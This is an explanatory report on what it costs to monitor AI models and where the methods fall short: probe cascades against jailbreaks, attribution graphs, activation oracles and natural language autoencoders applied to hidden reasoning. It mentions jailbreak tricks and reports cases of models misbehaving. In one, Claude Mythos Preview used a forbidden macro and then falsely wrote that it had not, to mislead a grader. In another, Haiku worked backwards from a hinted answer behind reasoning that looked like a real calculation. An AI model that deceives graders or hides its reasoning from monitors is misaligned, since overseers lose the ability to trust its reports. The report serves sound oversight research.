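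The size of the accuracy gain is unclear because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The researchers also found the best point by sweeping thresholds on the test data, which makes it look slightly better than it is. The evidence for the compute saving is much stronger than the evidence for the accuracy gain.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, arrived at a similar design for a different kind of misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for blocking jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier system checked prompts and responses separately, and attackers got past it by, for example, having Claude call chemical reagents "food flavorings". Reading each response together with its prompt made such tricks easier to spot but used 50 percent more compute.

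The researchers then tried a cascade of two text classifiers. The first cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. If the second classifier's cost is 1, the formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that total, which matches the share they report. In the final system, a linear probe replaces the first classifier and escalates about 5.5 percent of traffic. The probe's cost is close to zero, so the total falls to roughly 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure, which also matches the reported saving.

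Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the classifier overhead at about 1 percent of compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, down from 23.7 percent for the first generation. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that uses less compute.

Unlike Google's probe, Anthropic's can't flag an exchange by itself. Every exchange it scores above a threshold goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, which somewhat supports the idea that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. They also found that combining the two worked better than using either alone.

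The probe also reads every layer while Claude is writing. This complicates training because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a response that ends harmfully may begin with several harmless paragraphs. The training procedure therefore gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, and averages scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't cause an exchange to be flagged. Reading fewer layers would have made the training data easier to store, but it let more attacks through. Google's team kept its single layer of activations on disk, while Anthropic's team found it faster to recompute all the layers than to transfer them.

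In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. The paper contrasts this with the 0.38 percent originally published for the first generation, but reports only 0.073 percent for that older design in its own comparison. The cascade of two text classifiers refused slightly less than the final system, at 0.036 percent. Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design. Because the lower rate is based on a single event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028, so the ranking of the two designs is uncertain. No attacker found a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions.

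The probe comparisons used exchanges cut to 20,000 tokens, so they provide little evidence about the million-token inputs that caused problems for Google. Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its outputs. Google's results on rewritten attacks don't fit this claim well, since the rolling probe missed 42 percent of them and the text monitor missed 21 percent. Even so, Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was also deploying probes to flag misuse of Claude's cybersecurity skills in real time.

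### When there is no text to escalate

Both systems look for users who want something harmful, and the evidence for that is in the text. But they show that a company can run a probe on all of its traffic with very little compute, and that a probe can find a short passage in a very long input. A probe like Anthropic's, which scores each token as the model produces it, could in principle score latent steps the same way.

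The rest of the design would be harder to apply to latent reasoning. Anthropic's training labels came from a text classifier that read the exchanges, and a latent step would have no text for it to read. Nobody has a collection of models' concealed plans comparable to the thousands of real jailbreaks that attackers can supply on request.

The second stage has the same problem because it reads only the transcript. If a plan existed only in the activations, the probe might detect it, but the text monitor could easily clear the conversation. An operator would need a second stage that interprets activations. If a person did this work, Anthropic's escalation rate of 5.5 percent would produce 55,000 cases per million conversations. At five minutes each, these would take about 4,600 analyst hours, and five minutes is very little time to work out what a set of activations means.

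## Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku: hours of expert work for one prompt

Circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025, takes an analyst far more than five minutes per case. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to turn a prompt into an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others as the model produced one output token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

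One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would probably answer in two hops, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Haiku might do the same within a forward pass, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. A text monitor can't distinguish the two, because "Texas" never appears in the text.

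### Training a readable substitute

Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token position separately using many units called neurons. Neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often does several unrelated jobs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way to avoid this problem. A transcoder is a separate network trained to produce the same output as a feed-forward layer from the same input, using a larger set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Unlike the sparse autoencoders behind GateWatch's rules, which rewrite an activation as features, a transcoder uses features to replace a step of the computation.

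Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer 3, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃,

where a₁ lists how active each layer-1 feature is, and the trained matrix D₁₃ converts that list into a contribution to layer 3. Training reduces the gap between the predicted and real outputs, while a penalty on active features keeps their number small.

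Cross-layer transcoders make attribution graphs shorter. On a test prompt pairing Copenhagen with its country, ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders merged these into features at layer 1.

Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each token. Training the transcoder requires no labels, unlike training a probe. An analyst works out what a feature means only when it appears in a graph, by reading passages of text that activate it.

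### A replacement model for one prompt

Substituting the transcoder for all the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model, but it is fairly unreliable because small errors in one layer can grow in the next. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer research model, using text where that model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. With their largest transcoder, the replacement model matched the original model's top prediction only half the time.

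The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. For the Dallas prompt, they run Haiku and record the difference between the real and predicted feed-forward outputs at every layer and token. They add these differences back as fixed corrections, which appear in the graph as error nodes. They also freeze some scaling factors and Haiku's attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from each earlier one.

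The corrections guarantee that the local model reproduces Haiku's activations and output on this prompt exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way inside. Another prompt would need different corrections and attention patterns.

### Computing and pruning the graph

Freezing these parts makes one feature's direct influence on another a product of two numbers. If the first feature's activation is a, and each unit of activation raises the later feature's input by w, the edge between them has strength a × w.

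Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and the weight w from it to a "Texas" feature is 0.5. The edge between them is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the Texas feature also receives 0.6 from an error node and −0.3 from another feature, its total input is 2 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 2.3, and the graph accounts for all of it.

The software finds these weights with backward passes, which run the model's calculations in reverse. One pass from the Texas feature gives the effect of every earlier feature on it, and the software repeats this for each active feature. The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens, so at Haiku's average of 235 features per token, the software runs about 2,350 passes and produces more than a million possible edges.

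Pruning removes most of them automatically. The program scales each node's incoming edges so that their sizes add up to 1, then multiplies along each path to the output. If Dallas supplies 60 percent of Texas's input and Texas supplies 30 percent of Austin's, that path contributes 18 percent of Austin's input. With the scaled edges in a matrix A, the total influence over paths of every length is

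A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 percent of what remains. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

Pruning a graph further makes it easier to read but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues measure completeness as the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features still in the graph, weighted by how much each node matters for the output. For a prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

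### Labelling and grouping by hand

Most of the steps up to this point are automated, though a person chooses the prompt and the output token to explain. But even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and someone has to work out what they mean.

An analyst starts by labelling features. A feature that is active only on the word "Dallas" is easy to label, but features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract. The analyst then groups features that play the same role in this prompt into a supernode. For example, one feature responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal aspect is irrelevant to this prompt, so the analyst puts the feature in the "Texas" supernode with the other Texas features. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic clustering methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed.

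The feature labels can be wrong, and for most subjects they can't be checked exhaustively. In a study of addition, the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

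For the Dallas prompt, the finished diagram shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a group called "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promote "Austin", partly through a group called "say Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin". The diagram suggests that Haiku does the two-hop reasoning and uses a shortcut at the same time.

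### Testing the diagram on Haiku

The diagram is a hypothesis about Haiku, because it describes the replacement model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features' contributions inside Haiku itself. They finalized the feature labels and groups before looking at the results.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active but "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it answer with something other than a capital. They then ran the same analysis on a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the original prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

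The Sacramento result is the strongest evidence for the two hops. The fall in the Texas features is weaker evidence, because the procedure guarantees some of the direct effects the graph predicts. It holds feed-forward outputs at chosen values up to a certain layer, so up to that layer a feature can only respond as the graph predicts. The graph's predictions about later effects, especially the output word, could have been wrong.

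The researchers often had to push features well below zero to change the output, although switching them off should have been enough. They suspect their features capture only part of the mechanism. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. But when Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original, the two diverged more and more over later layers.

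The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is harder to confirm. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows, in a small artificial model whose workings are known, that a cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a multi-hop calculation as a sum of single hops. The penalty on active features can encourage this. If A activates B and B activates C, a transcoder that lets A write directly to C's layer may be able to leave B out, which lowers the penalty and still gives the right output.

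The evidence from real language models is preliminary and comes from only a week of work. If the same thing happens in Haiku, the graph overstates the shortcut. That still wouldn't account for the Texas step, which the transcoder kept despite any pressure to drop it.

### Finding a mechanism nobody had named

In the Dallas case, an analyst could easily have guessed that Texas mattered and trained a probe for it. But Anthropic's researchers also found mechanisms they hadn't expected, and nobody would have trained probes for those.

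Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and Haiku's second line ended in "rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that Haiku didn't plan ahead. They expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line.

The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added "green" at the line break, it wrote a line ending in "green". The same intervention at any other token had no effect.

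Once researchers know this, a probe on line breaks might well detect planned rhymes with far less work. Lindsey and colleagues say that linear probes and other simple tools can test a hypothesis once somebody has one, but they expect that coming up with the hypothesis will often be the hardest part. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

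Another finding, more directly relevant to monitoring, came from a test in which Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, and gave it a hint about the answer. Haiku's written reasoning looked like a normal calculation, but the graph showed it working backwards from the hinted answer to find an intermediate value that would produce it.

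Without a hint, Haiku sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it in the activations. This absence is weaker evidence than seeing the model work backwards from a hint, because the graph covers only part of what the model does, and the calculation could have taken place in the part the transcoder failed to capture.

### Chip-hours and analyst hours

Training the transcoder takes the same amount of compute however many prompts analysts later study. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, takes 210 hours to train on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. They estimate 3,844 hours for a transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version. The probes in McKenzie and colleagues' study took up to two hours each on an older chip.

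The larger Gemma run takes 18 times as much compute because it has 2.5 times as many features, three times as many training tokens, model activations about 1.6 times as long, and about 1.6 times as many layers for each feature to write to. These factors multiply to about 19.

The Haiku transcoder had 30 million features, six times as many as in the larger Gemma estimate, and was trained on about 16 billion tokens, over five times as many. If Haiku had the same number of layers and activation length as Gemma 2 9B, training would take about 32 times as many H100-hours, or about 123,000. This is a rough guess because Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's dimensions. Analysts can reuse one transcoder for any number of prompts and questions, but they need a new probe for each target behaviour.

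The compute for each graph is a marginal cost, and it rises in proportion to the number of active features. For a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters, suppose a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass. The Dallas graph's 2,350 passes over ten tokens then take

2,350 × 10 × 2 × 10 billion = 470 trillion operations.

This is about a third of the compute a 70-billion-parameter model needs to process 10,000 tokens. It's a lot for a ten-token prompt, but it probably costs much less than an hour of an expert's time. Ameisen and colleagues still limited one of their evaluations to 260 prompts because of the cost of producing graphs.

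Interpreting one more short prompt demands more in analyst time than in compute. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation sometimes takes longer. Anthropic's summary gives "a few hours of human effort" for prompts of only tens of words, which is consistent with the first estimate if those hours include some validation. A second-hand account of a recording by Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, gives a similar figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced circuit tracer.

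Those hours often produce no useful explanation. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they note that this is hard to quantify. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each useful explanation takes four to eight hours. The figure would be lower if analysts give up early on hopeless graphs, as they may. But the researchers chose which prompts to try, and ordinary traffic could easily have a lower success rate, which would raise the figure.

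If attribution graphs were the second stage of a cascade, analysts would need 55,000 to 110,000 hours to study the 55,000 cases per million that Anthropic's probe escalates. This assumes one to two hours for a single output token in each conversation, and most of the graphs might explain little.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that attribution graphs would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation. They think that finding no problem in a graph should only slightly reduce an auditor's suspicion of a model.

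### Why longer reasoning is harder

Each graph explains one output token, so a 10,000-token trace would need 10,000 graphs. Even at an hour each, reading them would take about five years of full-time work. The software could reuse many edges from one graph to the next, since a token depends only on earlier ones, but an analyst would still have to interpret what led to each output.

If an auditor graphed only the final answer, the graph would treat the preceding text as given. It might show that the answer came from a number written 3,000 tokens earlier, but not why the model wrote that number. Explaining that would take another graph, and perhaps many more.

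Longer prompts also produce bigger graphs. At 235 active features per token, a 10,000-token context has 2.35 million active features, a thousand times as many as the Dallas prompt. Each backward pass covers up to a thousand times as many tokens, so the total compute can grow by a factor of a million, from 470 trillion operations to 470 quintillion. That is more than the 380 quintillion it takes to train the smaller Gemma transcoder. The number of possible edges grows about a millionfold, to more than a trillion.

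Ameisen and colleagues can avoid building the full graph by using a program that starts at the output, traces back from the most influential features first, and stops after a set number. With a limit of 5,000 features, the 10,000-token case would take about one quintillion operations, far fewer than the full graph. But the program would count every unexplored feature as an error, so the explanation could have large gaps. Looping adds to the problem because a graph would have to cover every pass through the repeated layers.

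Frozen attention causes a different problem, which more computing power can't fix. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". It didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, which is the interesting part. By investigating further, the researchers found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, but they still had to guess how attention used them.

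This could be a serious weakness for long chains of reasoning. A model that has written 5,000 tokens has to find the earlier result it needs for the next step, and it relies heavily on attention to do so. Anthropic says the method will have to improve, perhaps with help from AI, before it can handle chains of thousands of words.

The transcoder can also fail on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal. A model's private reasoning might differ just as much from the mostly ordinary text used to train a transcoder.

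### What has changed since March 2025

The figures for analyst time and success describe the method in early 2025, applied to a model released in October 2024. Two months after publishing the research, Anthropic released an open-source library that produces graphs for small open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Users can also create and label graphs on Neuronpedia without writing code.

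The library, *circuit-tracer*, works with pretrained transcoders, so anyone studying a supported model can skip the one-time training, which takes hundreds of H100-hours. Users can also change features and watch how the output responds, which lets them repeat tests like the Texas-to-California swap on open models.

The first Gemma graphs used transcoders from Google's GemmaScope project. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reports that a later version of the library added support for cross-layer transcoders and used memory more efficiently. The post also links to ready-made cross-layer transcoders and a two-part video course on reading the graphs. Neuronpedia has published joint replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

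These releases make graphs much easier to produce, and more people can now learn to read them. Labelling features and grouping them into supernodes still take most of an analyst's time, although researchers have begun to automate the grouping.

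## Replacing analyst hours with calls to a language model

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) presents a way to automate both the labelling and the grouping of features. A language model describes each feature in words, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes, without the clustering algorithms that had fallen short for Ameisen and colleagues.

### Sorting features by description

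Patel and colleagues built their graphs for Gemma-2-2B with public transcoders, one per layer, and used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to annotate them. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five passages that activate it and a list of the output tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, called supernodes, using their descriptions, the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens. It processes the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each one to an existing group, leaving it out or, rarely, starting a new group. Finally, it merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

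A language model can annotate a graph pruned to between 40 and 80 features for about 5 cents, and one with about 585 features for about 60 cents. Annotation by hand takes one to two hours, which costs $100 to $200 if an analyst's time costs $100 an hour.

Patel and colleagues compared automatic supernodes, or groups of features, with human ones on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. A language model read a summary of each supernode and tried to pick out which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. It succeeded 67 percent of the time with the human supernodes and 81 percent with automatic ones of roughly similar size. It scored 82 percent with both kinds when it had to find the five passages out of ten that activate a supernode's features.

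The 81 percent score probably overstates how well the pipeline groups features, because GPT-5 mini formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. An analyst may group two features because they do the same job in one prompt, as with the Texas law feature in the Dallas graph, and her score can be lower as a result. Neither score measures whether a group played the role in Gemma that its name suggests.

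The two-hop test is better evidence on that point. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the right features were in the graph but the pipeline failed to group them, and in the third, the pruned graph lacked those features. Switching off the supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling their strength raised it, so the groups affect the output. But the researchers knew in advance what each intermediate step should be, and an analyst looking for an unexpected mechanism would not.

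The pipeline did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found. Anthropic's researchers had similar trouble with Haiku's addition features when they relied on text examples, which are most of the information GPT-5 mini receives. The pipeline also ignores each feature's layer and position and all the edges between features, so it effectively treats the graph as a ranked list of active features.

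Patel and colleagues also tried an open-ended search. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and reviewed the top ten themselves. At 5 cents each, the annotation would have cost about $50, whereas doing it by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the prompt never mentioned water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which they take as a sign of planning. They may be right, but "North Fork" is a common river name and the features could just reflect that association. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs by hand, so the search doesn't show what GPT-5.4 missed.

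### Grouping features by what they do

An earlier workflow, described in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025), groups features using measurements instead of descriptions. It starts from a prompt and generates short test sentences, each aimed at one concept. For the Dallas prompt, the concepts might be Dallas, Texas and capital cities. The software runs the model on these sentences, records how strongly each feature responds to each word, and puts features with similar response patterns into the same supernode. A feature that peaks on "Texas" in every sentence belongs with Texas, while one that peaks on "is" just before a capital probably belongs with "say a capital".

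The method sorts features by fixed rules, so anyone can check why a feature ended up in its group. Measurement could also have exposed the mislabelled addition features in Haiku if the test sentences had included suitable sums. But if a model's reasoning involved a concept missing from the method's list, the features for that concept might end up in the wrong group or in none.

Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, then tested the groups causally with 45,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B that swapped one entity for another, much as Anthropic's researchers had swapped Texas for California. The labelled supernodes had the predicted effects in all four factual domains they studied. Software can therefore also run the interventions, at least when the question makes the expected result obvious. The expected result is much less obvious when the hypothesis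 is that a model is hiding something.

### Asking a model about an activation

It's also possible to skip the graph. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds a saved activation v to the activation h at each placeholder:

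h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|,

where |h| is the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, v shrinks to length 10 before the addition, so activations from different layers all arrive at a comparable strength.

The training set had about a million examples. These included questions about the hidden instructions given to a model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks in which the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations. Training took 10 H100-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with the thousands estimated for a transcoder on a model of similar size.

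A query takes one forward pass for each token of the answer. The first pass also processes the prompt, so a yes-or-no answer needs only one pass, but each pass runs through a model as large as the one under study. Suppose an auditor splits a 10,000-token trace into windows of 20 activations and asks the same yes-or-no question about each, using 20 more tokens for the wording. The oracle then runs 500 passes over 40 tokens each, or 20,000 tokens in total. Checking the trace for one thing therefore takes about twice the compute of producing it.

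The oracles did well compared with other tools, but many of their answers were wrong. One test used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best existing interpretability method. Another test asked oracles for facts about fictional people that other models had learned in fine-tuning. The oracles got about 14 percent right on open models and 35 percent on Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of those facts appeared in the prompt, so the oracles must have extracted something from the activations. But Karvonen and colleagues didn't train the oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often answered even when their confidence was low.

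*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles gave vague answers and, when pressed for detail, confident fabrications. Many apparent successes came from what the paper calls text inversion, in which the oracle infers the words near the activation and answers from those. If the oracle does nothing more, a text monitor could get the same answer with less compute by reading the words directly.

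*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the poor results to how the answers were scored. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "No", but it reached an AUROC of 0.83 when scored by comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". A simple filter for invented answers is to ask ten times and accept an answer only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent but left an answer for only 19.4 percent of the items. Out of 1,000 questions, an unfiltered oracle would get 466 right and 534 wrong. The filtered one would get 183 right and 11 wrong and leave 806 unanswered, at ten times the compute.

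That could be a good trade for an auditor looking for leads, but a monitor has to cover every case. Probes are still better for narrow, predefined questions. Bauer and colleagues gave their oracles extra training on several such tasks, but the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

### Explanations that nobody asked for

An oracle needs a question, and a leading question can suggest its own answer. Natural language autoencoders, probably the strongest successor so far, don't need one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a written explanation, and the reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. The verbaliser's reward is

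−|h − ĥ|²,

so it learns to write text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. Nobody has to know the correct explanation.

Both copies start by training on summaries of text written by Claude, because without this step some runs degenerated into garbled text. After this step, the reconstructions capture 30 to 40 percent of the variation between activations, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80 percent.

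An explanation can be almost 500 tokens long. A 300-token explanation of one activation takes 300 forward passes through a model the size of the target, and explaining every position in a 10,000-token trace at that length means generating 3 million tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls it impractical to explain every token of a long transcript or to use the method for large-scale monitoring during training. Each target model also needs its own verbaliser. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), training a new one for every fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit, so its experiments reuse the original model's verbaliser.

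When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude suspected a test, they explained 50 random tokens per transcript. At 300 tokens per explanation, the output totals 15,000 tokens, one and a half times the length of a 10,000-token trace. Sampling also misses short passages. If the evidence occupies 20 of 10,000 positions, 50 random picks have about a 10 percent chance of hitting any of it. Sampling seems to have missed evidence this way in a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, where suspicion appeared more often in Claude's own writing than in the sampled explanations.

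The explanations have still led to useful findings. During testing, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its script claiming that it had used none. The model gave no reason in its text, but the explanations described an attempt to mislead a grader. Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a sum came to 491 although researchers had rigged its calculator tool to return 492. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph the researchers then built supported this. They also gave the method to an automated auditor investigating a model with a hidden motive. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with this method and less than 3 percent of the time with other tools.

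But many of the claims in these explanations are invented. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the individual claims in the output of four publicly released autoencoders against the text the model had been reading, and found that between 76 and 93 percent were unsupported or contradicted. For a sentence giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation gave three different wrong names. Still, the explanations often get the gist right. A language model that saw only the explanations could answer simple questions about the texts with 79 to 86 percent accuracy.

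These percentages don't measure how often an explanation is wrong about the model itself. If a model plans to write "rabbit" and the explanation mentions a rabbit, Lek and colleagues' test would count the claim as unsupported, although it's what an auditor wants to know. An auditor can't easily tell such a claim from an invented name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because those claims are more often true. More training of the same kind may not make explanations more reliable. The same researchers found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In Lek and colleagues' three reruns, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, though a modified reward limited the increase.

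In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to make errors easier to spot by first recovering the source text from the activation, then having a separate model answer questions about that text. Their method recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the gist than the best alternative. People can inspect the recovered text, but the method deliberately does what critics of the oracles call text inversion, so it seems less suited to finding reasoning that the text doesn't contain.

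### How far this scales

Together, these methods can label features, group them and draft an explanation with almost no human work. An analyst still has to choose which transcript and output to examine, and decide what result would show that the explanation is wrong. The hardest task to automate is judging whether an explanation is complete. Better labels can't reveal a mechanism that the transcoder failed to capture. An analyst may notice that a graph missing that mechanism makes no sense, but GPT-5 mini may well sort its features into tidy groups anyway.

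Lindsey and colleagues expect finding a hypothesis to be the hardest part. If they are right, automation helps where it is most needed, because a language model can now propose a hypothesis for a few cents. Most of its proposals can be wrong as long as testing them takes little compute and analyst time. Anthropic's probe escalates 55,000 of every million conversations. Using a language model to annotate one 585-feature graph for each escalated conversation would cost about $33,000, instead of taking analysts 55,000 to 110,000 hours.

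Checking the results takes up many of the analyst hours saved. At ten minutes per graph, checking 55,000 graphs takes about 9,200 hours. A language model could cut this to about 92 hours by forwarding only the most suspicious 1 percent, as in the Wikipedia search. But the judge in that search was looking for interesting graphs, so its results provide little evidence of how well a judge would recognise misconduct.

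Automated annotation also takes compute. Annotating the 585-feature graph used 942,000 tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5 mini, but if it uses 10 billion parameters per token, that comes to about 19 quadrillion operations, 40 times the earlier estimate for building the Dallas graph. For a longer context, if pruning left a tenth of the 2.35 million features active over 10,000 tokens, annotating the graph for a single output token would cost about $240 at the same price per feature, not counting the compute needed to build it. The claim that automation makes circuit analysis scalable therefore holds up fairly well for finding leads in large numbers of short prompts, but not yet for explaining a long chain of reasoning.

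Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be particularly valuable for models that reason in latent steps, because there is no written reasoning to read instead. This also makes it harder to catch claims that an oracle has made up. An auditor can check a made-up quotation against the transcript, but she can check a claim about a continuous thought only if she already knows what the model should be computing at that step.

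## Coconut and CODI: decoding six latent steps in small models

School arithmetic is one of the few subjects where an auditor knows what a model should be computing at each step, because the standard solution lists the intermediate results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) used such problems in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* to test how much of a continuous-thought model's reasoning can be recovered by software.

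The study covers Coconut and a later design, CODI, which passes each activation through a small two-layer network before feeding it back into the model. Both learn from written solutions. Coconut's training gradually replaces written steps with latent ones, while CODI trains the model to match a version of itself that reasons in words.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe built each design on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and on Llama-3.2-1B, an open Meta model about ten times that size. Every model took six latent steps, or thoughts, before answering. The researchers trained separate versions for three datasets. GSM8k-Aug contains arithmetic word problems with solutions of one to eight steps. PrOntoQA and ProsQA contain logic puzzles about made-up categories, and the Alex puzzle comes from ProsQA.

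### Turning a thought back into words

Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, multiplies an activation by the model's output matrix. A latent step skips this multiplication, but an auditor can still do it to see which words score highest.

The output matrix has one row of H weights for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Projecting one activation is therefore like running V linear probes at once, and it takes about 2HV operations. GPT-2 Small has activations of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each projection takes

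2 × 768 × 50,257 ≈ 77 million operations.

That is a lot for a model whose layers use only about 170 million operations per token. Developers of latent models have a reason to avoid this step, which *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) describes as computationally demanding and replaces with a lightweight substitute during reasoning. An auditor who projects every thought uses some of the compute that the design was meant to save.

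Projecting activations onto the vocabulary takes a smaller share of the compute in a forward pass as models grow. In a 70-billion-parameter model with activations of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256, projecting the last layer's activations takes 2.1 billion operations, or 1.5 percent of a forward pass. But projecting the activations of all 80 layers would take 168 billion operations, more than the 140 billion in the forward pass itself.

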